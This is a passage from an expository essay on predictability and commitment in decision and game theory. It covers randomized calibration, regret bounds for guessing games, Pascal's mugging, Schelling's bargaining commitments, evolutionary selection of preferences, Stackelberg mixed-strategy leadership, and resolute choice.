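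The opponent can defeat the forecaster while controlling only some of the days. Belot imagines two players who take turns adding a run of days to the record, with each run as long as the player likes. Whatever the first player does, the second can keep adding days that go against the forecasts until the forecaster's average error is at least 25 percentage points, either on the days when she said less than 50 percent or on the others. Belot uses this game to show that, for any given forecaster, most sequences of weather defeat her in a precise topological sense, although a coherent forecaster assigns those sequences a total probability of zero. This result doesn't make failure likely in practice. Dawid cites evidence that experienced weather forecasters are well calibrated on the whole, and real weather doesn't respond to forecasts.

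### Keeping the draw hidden

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that the forecaster can escape by randomizing. On a given day she might say 30 percent or 60 percent with equal probability. The opponent may know this, but he has to choose the weather before he learns which number she drew. With a suitable randomizing rule, she can bring her forecasts as close as she likes to the actual frequencies, whatever the opponent does.

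Their shorter proof, in *Calibration* (2011), treats forecasting as a game in which the forecaster wants a low calibration error and the opponent wants a high one. Suppose the opponent has to reveal his mixed strategy, though not the results of his draws. The forecaster can then work out the true chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest hundredth, so her error will be small. When each side has finitely many options and one side's gain is the other's loss, the minimax theorem implies that a player who chooses her mixed strategy first can guarantee the same average result as one who sees her opponent's mixed strategy before choosing. The forecaster therefore has a randomized rule that keeps her average error small against every opponent.

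The forecaster can reveal this rule in full as long as her random draws stay hidden. In *Faster online calibration without randomization*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) describe the usual opponent in this literature as seeing everything she does except her randomization. Against this opponent, the calibration error can shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, and Gupta and Ramdas prove that in general it can't shrink faster.

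If the opponent sees each forecast before he acts, randomizing can't guarantee calibration. But Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, show that the forecaster can meet a more lenient standard without randomizing. This standard groups together days with nearly equal forecasts. Suppose it rains on 10 of the 200 days when she said 30.01 percent, and on 80 of the 100 days when she said 29.99 percent. By the strict standard she is badly calibrated. But it rained on 90 of the 300 days when she said about 30 percent, so she passes the lenient test. Against the simple opponent, she can alternate between 50.01 and 49.99 percent. The weather then alternates too, and it rains on half the days when she said about 50 percent. Foster and Hart prove that a single deterministic rule can pass this test against all opponents, including those who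 know the rule.

So whether a predictable forecaster passes depends on how finely her critics sort her forecasts. Passing either test proves little about her knowledge. Foster and Vohra point out that someone who says 50 percent every day is perfectly calibrated if wet and dry days alternate, although a better forecaster would say 0 and 100 percent in turn. They also report a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that end after finitely many days and nearly always pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass any such test with the same high probability by randomizing. A forecaster who passes either test can also lose every bet she takes at her announced odds if her opponent controls the weather.

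### Ten thousand guesses

The advantage of randomizing is easier to measure when the player only has to guess yes or no. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds, and the player learns the right answer after each guess. Hazan shows in *Lecture Notes* (2019) that an opponent can make a deterministic player wrong in every round. The opponent uses the player's rule to predict each guess, then makes the other answer correct. The better of two constant strategies, always guessing yes or always guessing no, would have been wrong at most 5,000 times, because exactly one of them is right in each round.

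A coherent player that always gives the answer it considers more likely will expect at least an even chance of being right, even after 9,999 consecutive errors.

A player who tosses a fair coin will be wrong about 5,000 times, whatever the opponent does. But the player does no better when one answer is much more common than the other. A better method gives "yes" and "no" a starting weight of 1 each, and cuts a guess's weight by a fixed percentage whenever it is wrong. In each round, the player says yes or no at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Suppose the cut is 10 percent, and "yes" has been wrong three times and "no" once. The weights are then 0.9³ = 0.729 and 0.9, so the player says yes with probability 0.729/1.629, or about 45 percent.

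The opponent may know these probabilities. He can make an error more likely than not by going against the heavier guess, but that reduces its weight and brings the probabilities closer to one half. Greenstreet, Harvey and Sanches Portella (2022), in *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts*, give a limit on how much he can gain. Over T rounds and with n constant guesses to choose from, a player who uses a suitable cut makes on average at most

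√((T/2) ln n)

more errors than the best of those guesses. With 10,000 rounds and two guesses, this is √(5,000 × 0.693), or about 59. So if the better constant guess is wrong 5,000 times, the randomized player is wrong at most about 5,059 times on average, compared with 10,000 for the deterministic player. If the better guess is wrong only 3,000 times, the limit is about 3,059. A method that Thomas Cover published in 1967 reduces the excess from 59 to about 40, and over long games no method can do noticeably better.

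This guarantee requires no assumption about where the answers come from. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2016) note in *A Tutorial on Online Supervised Learning with Applications to Node Classification* that if 30 percent of the answers turn out to be yes, the player will be wrong about 30 percent of the time, even without knowing in advance that the answers would be unbalanced. They add that no deterministic method can do this.

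The advantage over deterministic players is limited, however. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) finds that randomized learners are only about twice as good. For example, they err 25 percent of the time when deterministic learners err 50 percent of the time. A deterministic player can use the same weights and always follow the heavier guess. By Hazan's bounds, if the better constant guess is wrong just 100 times in 10,000 rounds, this player will be wrong at most about 233 times with a well-chosen cut to the weights. To make it wrong in every round, the opponent has to make the two answers about equally common. Predictability therefore does the most harm when the opponent can choose any answers, and much less when something outside his control keeps most of them the same.

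These results apply to guessing games. In other games, such as repeated sales, an opponent who knows how a player learns may be able to plan moves that exploit this.

### Pascal's mugging

The opponents so far have all profited from predicting what the agent would do. The mugger in Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) needs to know only what kind of utility function his victim has. He has no weapon, but he persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward in return. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly a lie, but he maximizes expected utility, and his utility function is *unbounded*, which means there is no limit to how good an outcome can be for him.

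Suppose Pascal values every extra day of happy life equally, and thinks there is a one in ten quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will grant him a thousand quadrillion such days. The promise is then worth 100 days to him, which is more than the wallet, so he pays. The mugger doesn't need to know how skeptical Pascal is, because he can name a larger number if Pascal refuses. The mugger is exploiting Pascal's transparency, and Pascal would gain little by being less predictable. If Pascal tossed a coin to decide whether to pay, he would still lose half a wallet on average.

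One defense is for Pascal to become more skeptical as the promises grow. He pays if p(V) × V is greater than c, where V is the utility of the promised reward, p(V) is the probability that paying will bring it, and c is the utility of keeping the wallet. He is therefore safe only if p(V) never exceeds c/V. Broadly, a reward ten times as good must be at most a tenth as likely. Wilder promises do deserve less belief, but it is hard to justify reducing the probability this quickly for every number the mugger could name. Someone with the magical power to grant a thousand quadrillion days could perhaps grant ten times as many just as easily.

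Pascal could also ask whether the money in his wallet could do more good elsewhere, as in Bales's reply to the £100 swindler. This might give him a reason to refuse a particular mugger, but the comparison may not favor keeping the wallet.

A bounded utility function gives more reliable protection. If no outcome can be worth more than some maximum M, a promise can persuade Pascal only if he gives it a probability above c/M. If the best possible outcome is worth a million wallets to him, he will ignore any promise that he thinks has less than a one-in-a-million chance of coming true, whatever its size. The mugger may be able to predict Pascal perfectly, but he can't profit from it unless he can make himself more believable.

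Pascal broke none of the four axioms when he gave the mugger his wallet for a finite reward. Defenders of coherence could argue that his mistake was still a kind of incoherence, but their argument only supports bounded utility. The axioms allow unbounded utility if every gamble has finitely many outcomes. But a gamble could also have infinitely many, such as a ½ chance of 2 units of utility, a ¼ chance of 4, a ⅛ chance of 8, and so on forever. Each outcome adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. An agent that accepted this total would give up any ordinary good for any chance of the gamble, however small, which violates continuity.

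A bound on utility also creates a problem for an agent that cares about very large numbers. Suppose that saving a billion lives gives an agent 99.9 percent of its maximum utility, and that saving none gives it zero. The agent will then choose to save a billion lives for certain over a 99.8 percent chance of saving any larger number, even everyone who will ever live.

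## The view that adversaries reward visible commitment

The commitment view starts from cases in which an agent gains because its opponents know that it will keep to a rule. For example, a mugger who knew that Pascal never paid for promises would have no reason to approach him. Pascal would be as transparent as before and even easier to predict, but this would now protect his money.

The classic example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). A seller knows that a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, so he has no reason to believe the buyer's announcement that he won't go above $16,000. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. The bet makes his announcement true, and a seller who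 would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale will accept that price.

The bet is useless if the seller doesn't know about it or can undo it. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller could offer him a small sum to release the buyer. Schelling suggests that the buyer could make this too expensive by betting with many people. Negotiators can also commit themselves without a bet. The buyer may represent a board of directors that has authorized $16,000 and won't meet again for months. Union officials may stir up their members before wage talks, so that the employer can see that the officials would lose their positions if they settled for less. Schelling wrote that in bargaining "weakness is often strength," because negotiators like these gain from having fewer options.

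Threats raise the same problem as the buyer's announcement. Someone who threatens an act that would hurt both sides has no reason to carry it out once the threat has failed, and the opponent knows this. Schelling says the person could pretend to want revenge badly enough to ignore the harm to themselves, but he adds that this is probably most available to people who really are vengeful. *The Art of Commitment* similarly says that seeming fully rational and in control does not always help a government deter other countries.

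The economist Robert Frank developed this idea into a theory of emotions. The abstract of Frank's *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987) begins with a person who blushes when lying. The blush is embarrassing, but people who know about it have a reason to trust what the person says. According to Collins's *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (2012), Frank's later book also treats guilt and anger as commitments. Guilt stops people from cheating when they would gain from it, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when they lose more than they gain by it.

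Suppose an investor can hand $10 to a partner who will turn it into $30 and can then share the money or keep it. If the investor knows that the partner cares only about money, the investor keeps his $10 and the partner gets nothing. If the investor knows that guilt would make the partner return half, he invests, and each ends up with $15.

### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If she accepts, they divide the money that way, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose the sum is $10 and offers are in whole dollars. A responder who wants only money will accept $1, because it is more than nothing, so a proposer who knows this offers $1 and keeps $9. But if he knows that she refuses anything below $4, his best offer is $4, and she gains $3 without having to refuse anything. If he doesn't know this, he offers $1, she refuses,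 and her refusal costs her $1.

*The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes an experiment on whether an angry face makes such a rule believable. Participants were the proposers in an online game with a dollar at stake. Before making an offer, each received a written demand and a short video of the responder, an actress who looked either angry or neutral. When she demanded 70 percent, proposers offered more on average if she looked angry. When she demanded 50 percent, her expression made no difference. Reed and DeScioli point out that responders often refuse offers of less than half, so a demand for half was credible without anger. The pattern fits Frank's theory better than it fits a general tendency to give in to angry people, although a dollar is a small stake.

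If proposers can choose their responders, they will avoid one who refuses low offers, whereas investors will look for a partner who feels guilt. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that models of how preferences evolve are incomplete if they ignore how preferences affect who deals with whom.

### Two firms

Economists study whether competition favors commitment with models that separate what an agent wants from what makes it successful. Each agent meets another and chooses whatever best satisfies its own preference, given what it expects the other to do. Its success depends only on its material payoff, such as money or offspring. Agents with higher payoffs have more descendants or more imitators, so their preferences become more common. A preference for something other than material payoff will therefore become less common, unless having it changes how others treat the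 agent.

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost. If they produce q₁ and q₂ units, they can sell them all at a price of 12 − q₁ − q₂. The first firm's profit is

q₁ × (12 − q₁ − q₂),

which is highest when q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2. The same holds for the other firm. If both maximize profit, each produces 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

Now suppose the first firm acts as if it received a bonus of 3 for every unit it sold, perhaps because its manager likes selling. The bonus doesn't count toward its profit, but it changes the firm's best response to (15 − q₂)/2. A rival that can see this expects a higher output and reduces its own. The only outputs that are best responses to each other are 6 and 3, which give a price of 3. The first firm earns 18 and its rival earns 9, so the first firm makes more profit than it did when profit was its only aim.

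If the rival can't see the bonus, it still produces 4 units. The first firm then produces (15 − 4)/2 = 5.5 units, the price falls to 2.5, and the firm earns 13.75. The same preference raises the firm's profit by 2 when the rival can see it and lowers the profit by 2.25 when the rival can't.

### Why a small distortion pays

This result does not depend on the particular numbers. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel prove in *What to Maximize if You Must* (2004) that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's preferences, some amount of distortion raises the player's material payoff if opponents can see it.

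The reason is easiest to see with a small bonus. If the bonus is t and the rival can't see it, the first firm's profit is

16 − t²/4.

If the rival can see it, the profit is

16 + 4t/3 − 2t²/9.

A hidden bonus of 0.3 lowers the firm's profit by about 0.02, but a visible one raises it by 0.38. The firm loses very little by producing slightly too much, because profit barely changes near the output that maximizes it. When the bonus is visible, the rival cuts its output in proportion to the bonus, and the firm benefits from the entire cut. Heifetz and colleagues show more generally that, at an equilibrium, a slight change in a player's own behavior has no first-order effect on its payoff, while the opponent's reaction almost always does.

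Since some distorted type does better against undistorted opponents, a population can't settle down to agents that purely maximize their material payoffs. This conflicts with Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman's argument from the 1950s that only firms that behave as if they were maximizing profit will survive competition.

The theorem requires that opponents see the preferences and play a Nash equilibrium given what they see. It also requires that players can vary their actions by small amounts and that the equilibrium does not lie at the edge of what they can do. When players have only a few options, a slight distortion may have no effect. For example, a responder who mildly dislikes unfair offers will still take $1 rather than nothing. The distortion must also have the right direction and size. In the two-firm example, a visible bonus above 6 leaves the firm with less than 16, and so does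 any visible penalty on sales.

"Almost every game" also has important exceptions. A wheat farmer whose harvest is too small for other farmers to notice gains nothing from being known to love growing wheat. Commitment doesn't help in games of pure conflict either, because it helps only if the opponent's best response is good for the agent. In matching pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss, so an agent that commits can at most avoid losing on average, by committing to play heads or tails with equal probability. The commitment view therefore applies to bargaining and markets, where the same outcome can hurt both sides, but it is of little use to a player taking a penalty kick.

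### Distorted but coherent

The firm with the bonus is as coherent as a firm that maximizes profit. It maximizes profit plus 3 for each unit sold, and a trader can't exploit it with a cycle of trades. So the selection in these models is between coherent agents with different utility functions. Money-pump arguments don't apply to this selection, because they concern only whether an agent does badly by its own standards. The evolutionary models count material payoffs, whatever the agent's standards are.

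The firm gains from being predictable. It earns 18 because the rival can foresee that it will produce more than 4 units. The rival is coherent too, and its best response to 6 units is to produce 3. The rival earns 9 instead of 16 partly because the first firm can count on that response.

The responder in the ultimatum game is coherent if she would rather have nothing than take $1 from an unfair division. If she wants only money and refuses the dollar because she resolved to, she acts against her own preference at that moment, which Gustafsson would call irrational. The house buyer avoids this difficulty because his bet makes him prefer to refuse a higher price.

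An agent can also commit by letting someone else decide. Heifetz and colleagues note that their theorem applies to delegation, so in almost every strategic situation a player can gain by hiring a delegate with different preferences. An owner who wants only profit can therefore gain by hiring a manager who also wants sales, provided that rivals can see what the manager wants. In Schelling's example, a car insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later claims.

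### When both sides commit

The first firm's rival can also adopt a bonus. If the rival's bonus is s, the first firm's best visible bonus is (12 − s)/4, which is 3 when the rival has none. When each firm chooses its best bonus given the other's, both choose 2.4. Each firm then produces 4.8 units, the price is 2.4, and each earns 11.52. Both earned more when neither had a bonus, but a firm that gave up its bonus alone would earn only 10.24. Heifetz and colleagues' formula for the bonus that a population of such firms would converge on also gives 2.4. They derive it for firms whose products are imperfect substitutes, so identical products are the limiting case.

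*Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) gives another example with a similar outcome. Two people fish in the same lake, and the more one fishes, the less the other gets for the same effort. If both care only about their own payoffs, each chooses an effort of 4 and gets 16. If one is visibly spiteful, so that she values her own payoff minus half of the other's, she fishes more and the other responds by fishing less. She then gets about 16.02, while the other gets about 14.98. A few spiteful people could therefore spread through a selfish population. But when two spiteful people share the lake, each gets about 14.81.

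In other games, selection favors visible kindness. Suppose each person's effort makes the other's more productive, by as much as it reduced the other's productivity in the lake. Two selfish people will get about 44.4 each. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, credits Alex Possajennikov with a formula for the stable preference. The formula implies that each person gives the other's payoff a third as much weight as their own. Two people with this preference work harder and get about 46.9 each. Visible commitment can therefore leave everyone better or worse off, depending on the game.

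Two sides can also commit themselves to incompatible terms. Schelling imagines a buyer and seller who bargain by letter and can make their offers binding. Each offer binds its writer on signing, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. The buyer may commit to paying no more than $16,000 while a letter committing the seller to at least $19,000 is already in the mail. Then there is no sale, although many prices would have suited both.

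Whether it is worth taking this risk depends on how likely the other side is to do the same. Suppose the seller would accept anything above $15,000, and that without commitments the two would agree on $17,500. The buyer values the house at $20,000, so he gains $2,500 at that price, $4,000 if only he commits, and $1,000 if only the seller does. If the seller commits with probability r, committing brings the buyer an average of

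4,000 × (1 − r),

while not committing brings him

2,500 × (1 − r) + 1,000 × r.

Committing is better when r is below 60 percent. The seller faces the same gains, so there is an equilibrium in which each side commits 60 percent of the time. In that equilibrium, they lose the sale 36 percent of the time, and each gains $1,600 on average. If neither could commit, each would gain $2,500.

In other equilibria, only one side commits, and each side would prefer to be the one that does. Schelling observes that being known to be unreachable can help, because someone who can't receive messages can't be deterred by the other side's commitment.

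An agent can also protect itself by ignoring the other's visible preferences. DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that agents are exploitable if they respond as well as possible to those preferences, as the usual models assume. The rival that responded to the bonus of 3 earned 9. If it had visibly committed to producing 4 units whatever happened, it would have earned 10. The first firm would have produced 5.5 units and earned 13.75, so it would not have gained from the bonus.

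Once DiGiovanni and colleagues allow fixed actions like this, kind or spiteful preferences are no longer the only stable outcome. If they also assume a penalty for the thought it takes to respond to others, the only stable strategy in a single game is to play that game's ordinary equilibrium action, which for the two firms is producing 4 units. But most agents play many different games, and learning a separate action for each carries a penalty too. When this penalty was large enough in their simulations, the population returned to maximizing a utility function that included the other player's payoff. One utility function can guide an agent through many situations, including some it has not met before, which gives agents a reason to behave like maximizers that has nothing to do with money pumps.

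### How much opponents can see

The bonuses and spiteful preferences in these examples leave both sides with less than they could have. Two firms that produced 3 units each would earn 18 apiece, compared with 11.52 when both have bonuses. In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), the economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya asked whether such wasteful outcomes can last when every possible preference can appear in the population. They studied games with finitely many options and found that when preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that the players could not all do better by adopting some other common strategy.

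The argument relies on newcomers who recognize one another. In the two-firm example, they would produce 4.8 units against the established firms, just as those firms do, but only 3 units against another newcomer. They would earn as much as everyone else in most encounters and more among themselves, so they would spread. An agent indifferent between all its options could behave this way. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that recognizing newcomers and treating them differently is more complex than always doing the same thing. If the penalty for complexity is large enough, the newcomers won't spread.

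Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found, however, that when preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs. The players then behave as if they cared only about those payoffs, and the two firms would go back to producing 4 units each. Other players don't yield to a commitment they can't see, so it only lowers the committed agent's own payoff.

Most real preferences are partly visible. Dekel and his coauthors found that, for outcomes in which players don't randomize, both conclusions broadly hold when preferences are almost perfectly visible or almost completely hidden. The exception is that some inefficient equilibria that are stable when nobody can see anyone's preferences become unstable when there is even a slight chance of seeing them.

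The two firms show how even a slight chance of being seen can matter. Suppose the rival sees the first firm's bonus one time in ten and otherwise produces 4 units, and the first firm knows which case it is in. A bonus of 3 would reduce the first firm's average profit to about 14.2, but a bonus of 0.27 would raise it to about 16.02, because a small distortion reduces profit very little when the rival doesn't see it. The rival would have to see a bonus of 3 more than about 53 percent of the time for it to raise average profit. Heifetz and colleagues likewise find in an example that selection doesn't eliminate distorted preferences when opponents observe them with some random error. So partial visibility may be enough for mild commitments to survive, but strong ones need opponents who can usually see them.

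### Faked commitments

If the first firm can pretend to have a bonus, it doesn't need a real one. When the rival believes in a bonus of 3 and produces 3 units, a firm that secretly wants only profit will produce 4.5 units, sell them at 4.5 each, and earn 20.25, more than the 18 it would earn with a real bonus. If rivals can't tell the difference, fakes will displace firms with real bonuses, and rivals will have less and less reason to cut their output. Once they ignore the signal and produce 4 units, a firm with a real bonus earns 13.75 again. Firms with real bonuses can do as well as fakes only if faking costs at least 2.25 more than showing a real bonus.

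Some signals meet this condition. Schelling notes that it is easier to prove a true statement than a false one, since an honest buyer can call on an auditor or a doctor. The bet on the house uses this by replacing a false claim with a true one. A delegate's instructions are less secure, because an owner could publish a contract that rewards the manager for sales and then privately tell the manager to maximize profit.

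The evidence on emotional signals is mixed. Reed and DeScioli describe an experiment in which they filmed people talking before a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Players who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, whether their smiles were posed or felt. But the people who received the smiles were not clearly more likely to cooperate in return, although other experiments have found that they are. In the ultimatum experiment, the experimenters had trained an actress to look angry, and proposers still offered her more. An angry face can evidently win a better offer without real commitment behind it, at least among strangers who meet once and have a dollar at stake.

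*Emotions as strategic signals* questions the game theory behind Frank's account. It interprets him as relying on the philosopher David Gauthier's constrained maximization, which it considers discredited. Roughly, Gauthier held that it is rational to become disposed to cooperate with others who have the same disposition, and then to cooperate even when cheating would bring a larger gain. But an agent free to adopt this disposition seems equally free to drop it once the other side has cooperated. Emotions avoid this problem only to the extent that people can't turn them on and off at will. Programs that read each other's source code may be in a better position, as long as each can verify that the code it reads is the code that will run.

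## The view that a coherent agent can also be unpredictable

According to the policy view, an agent can be both coherent and unpredictable because coherence is a property of its whole plan, and a coherent plan can still leave single choices to chance. For example, if a program chooses its moves by tossing a coin, opponents who can read its code may still be unable to predict what it will do.

An opponent may know what an agent wants, the odds that it will choose each option, or the choice it will actually make. The seller of the painting knows what the buyer wants. The opponent of a player who shows heads too often can profit from knowing her odds. The seller of the two boxes forecasts the choice itself. An agent can publish its wants and odds while keeping its choice hidden, and the effect depends on the game.

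### When only the choice needs hiding

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so each player knows what the other wants. A player can keep secret only the probabilities they use to choose a move and the move they end up choosing.

Suppose the stakes in matching pennies are uneven. The agent wins $3 if it shows heads and the predictor shows tails, and $1 if it shows tails and he shows heads. If the sides match, it pays him $1. Let p be the probability that the agent shows heads. If the predictor shows heads, the agent's average gain is

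(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p,

and if he shows tails, it is

3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1.

A predictor who knows p will choose the side that leaves the agent with less. The agent protects itself best by setting p to one third, which makes the two amounts equal. It then gains an average of 33 cents a round, whichever side the predictor shows. A fair coin would be a mistake, because a predictor who knew about it would always show heads and the agent would gain nothing.

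Hiding its odds wouldn't help the agent against a careful opponent. If the predictor shows heads two thirds of the time, the agent gains an average of 33 cents whichever side it chooses, so the predictor can hold the agent to that amount without knowing its odds.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options has this property. His minimax theorem, which also lies behind the forecaster's randomized rule, can be written as

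max over p of min over s of u(p, s) = min over q of max over r of u(r, q).

Here u is the agent's average payoff, p and q are the odds that the agent and the opponent choose, and r and s are single options. On the left, the opponent learns the agent's odds before replying, while on the right the agent learns the opponent's odds first. The two sides are equal, so a player who chooses the right odds loses nothing by publishing them. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, adds that skilled players who repeat the game should end up near this average payoff, because a player who was getting less could switch to odds that guarantee it.

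If the predictor can foresee the agent's choice, he matches it every time, and the agent loses $1 a round instead of gaining 33 cents. So in a zero-sum game, a player who has picked her odds well is bound to be hurt only if her opponent knows her actual choice, not if he knows just the odds.

An agent that plays safe in this way earns less than it could against weak opponents. If the predictor always shows tails, an agent that keeps to its odds gains 33 cents a round, when it could gain $3 by always showing heads. But always showing heads makes the agent predictable, and the predictor may have been showing tails to lure it into doing that.

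The theorem doesn't extend to games in which both sides can gain or lose together. The buyer of the painting loses most of what he could have gained as soon as the seller learns his limit, before anyone predicts his choice. Tossing a coin to decide whether to accept $99 wouldn't by itself recover that loss.

Cryptographers similarly separate what can be public from what must stay secret. Under a rule usually credited to the nineteenth-century linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. For example, a sender can write a message in binary digits and toss a coin for each one, changing the digit if the coin lands heads. The receiver uses a list of the tosses to undo the changes. An eavesdropper who knows the method and the odds learns nothing about the message's content without the list. The tosses are the key, and they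 serve the same purpose as the agent's hidden coin in matching pennies.

The rule also helps show which sources of randomness are good enough. Icard notes that for some tasks an agent could choose by whether a clock's second hand is on an odd or even number, but cryptographic problems require choices that virtually no conceivable computer could predict. The clock would fail Kerckhoffs's test because an opponent who learned the method could look at the clock too.

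### When the odds are worth showing

Outside zero-sum games, an agent can gain by letting its opponent see the probability of each of its actions. Conitzer illustrates this with a game between a leader, who chooses Up or Down, and a follower, who chooses Left or Right. The leader's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the leader and follower choose at the same time, the leader plays Up, which gives her one more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays Left, so each gets 1.

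Now suppose the leader can bind herself to Down and the follower can see that she has. He plays Right, because that gives him 1 instead of 0, and she gets 2. Down is worse for her than her other act whatever the follower does, but visibly committing to it doubles her payoff because it changes what he does. The firm in the earlier example gained in the same way when its visible bonus for sales made its rival produce less.

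She can do still better by committing to odds. If she binds herself to play Up with probability 49 percent and Down with probability 51 percent, the follower still does slightly better with Right. Her average payoff is

0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49.

As she moves toward even odds, her payoff approaches 2.5. At exactly even odds, Left and Right are equally good for the follower, so she gets 2.5 if he breaks the tie in her favor.

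The leader gets her best payoff only if the follower sees the odds but not the result of the toss. If he saw the result, he would play Left after Up and Right after Down, and she would average only 1.5. If he saw neither, he would expect Up and play Left. She therefore has to be transparent about the odds and unpredictable in her move, which does not follow from either the commitment view or the unpredictability view alone.

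Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove a general result of this kind for two-player games with finitely many options, in which the leader commits to a mixed strategy and the follower always chooses a best reply. As a set, the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as her payoffs in the Nash equilibria of the same game played simultaneously. The same holds for its correlated equilibria, in which both players follow advice based on a shared random signal and neither gains by ignoring it. According to their earlier report, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), the leader's possible payoffs form an interval, which in most games is a single number.

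*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* gives a simple reason to expect that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy can do at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium. If she commits to her part of the equilibrium, every option the follower might have used in it is still a best reply. If he breaks ties in her favor, he picks the best reply that suits her most, which can't be worse for her than the mixture he would otherwise have played.

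Whether commitment helps the leader depends on several conditions. The leader must be able to commit to odds rather than to a single act, which can be disastrous, as it would be for someone who visibly committed to rock in rock-paper-scissors. The commitment must be absolute, and the follower must see it before he moves. There must also be only one leader. In Schelling's example, a buyer and seller who both bind themselves by letter can lose the sale.

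### Ties and careless followers

The leader's best odds leave the follower indifferent, so her payoff depends on how he breaks the tie. If he plays Left against even odds, she gets 0.5 instead of 2.5. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove that this problem is typical. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range, then with probability one the leader has a single best commitment. That commitment is either a definite act to which the follower has only one best reply, or a mixture to which he has another best reply that is worse for her. They also show that it is rare for the best commitment to be a mixture where the worse reply lowers her payoff only negligibly.

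The leader can avoid the tie by giving up a little of her payoff.

| Chance of Down | Leader's average if the follower plays Right | Leader's average if he plays Left | What he gains by choosing Right over Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 51% | 2.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 60% | 2.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

At 51 percent, the follower loses only 0.02 by choosing Left, so a careless or mildly spiteful one might do it. At 60 percent, he loses ten times as much by choosing Left, and the leader gives up only 0.1 of her best possible payoff. Bulinski and colleagues likewise advise leaders to allow for followers who don't reply perfectly. This advice matters in practice because planners have used this kind of model to schedule airport patrols.

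This problem doesn't arise in zero-sum games, because all of an opponent's best replies give him the same payoff and therefore give the agent the same payoff too. A player who randomizes in matching pennies can ignore how her opponent breaks ties, but a leader who randomizes to influence a follower has to make cooperating clearly better for him than his alternatives.

### Resolute choice

The leader also has to do what she committed to. If the follower has chosen Right and her coin lands on Down, she could still play Up and get 3 instead of 2. Conitzer points out that merely announcing Down would therefore achieve nothing, since the follower would expect her to back out. A promise to use certain odds is even harder for him to check. If he sees her play Up, he can't tell whether she followed the coin. He would need a long record, because an honest leader with even odds will play Up ten times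 in a row only about once in a thousand tries.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes several ways of keeping to a plan. One is to arrange outside incentives, as the house buyer did with his bet. Another is to make oneself temporarily irrational. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational, and he begs the robber to kill the children. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by staying.

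The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that a rational agent often doesn't need bets or drugs to stick to a plan. It can be *resolute*, meaning that it adopts a good plan and carries it out even when it would choose differently if deciding afresh. A resolute leader plays Down when the coin lands on Down because that was her plan.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle tests the limits of this idea. A billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You'll have the money hours before you're due to drink, and you can keep it even if you don't. You can't use a bet or a hypnotist to give yourself the intention. An agent that always does what is best at the moment of choice won't drink, because by then drinking would only make it ill. It knows this about itself, so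 it can't form the intention and doesn't get the money. A resolute agent forms the intention, collects the million and drinks.

McClennen and David Gauthier conclude that being rational means deliberating in the way that best serves one's concerns, which may not pick the best act every time. An opponent who can read intentions will treat the resolute agent better even if, as many people think, it is absurd to call drinking the toxin rational when the money is already in the bank. How opponents treat the agent seems to matter more to what competition favors than whether the agent counts as rational.

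Like other commitments, resoluteness helps only if the opponent can recognize it. If the follower doesn't know the leader is resolute, he plays Left. The leader then averages 0.5 with even odds, when she could have got 1 by playing Up.

Keeping to a plan also protects agents that are not coherent. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man attached to a device that gives him an electric current, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between neighboring settings, so he always prefers the next one. But he would rather be at 0 than at 1,000, where the pain is excruciating, so his preferences form a cycle. If he follows them week by week, he ends up in agony, but if he decides in advance to stop at a comfortable setting and does, he ends up richer and in no pain.

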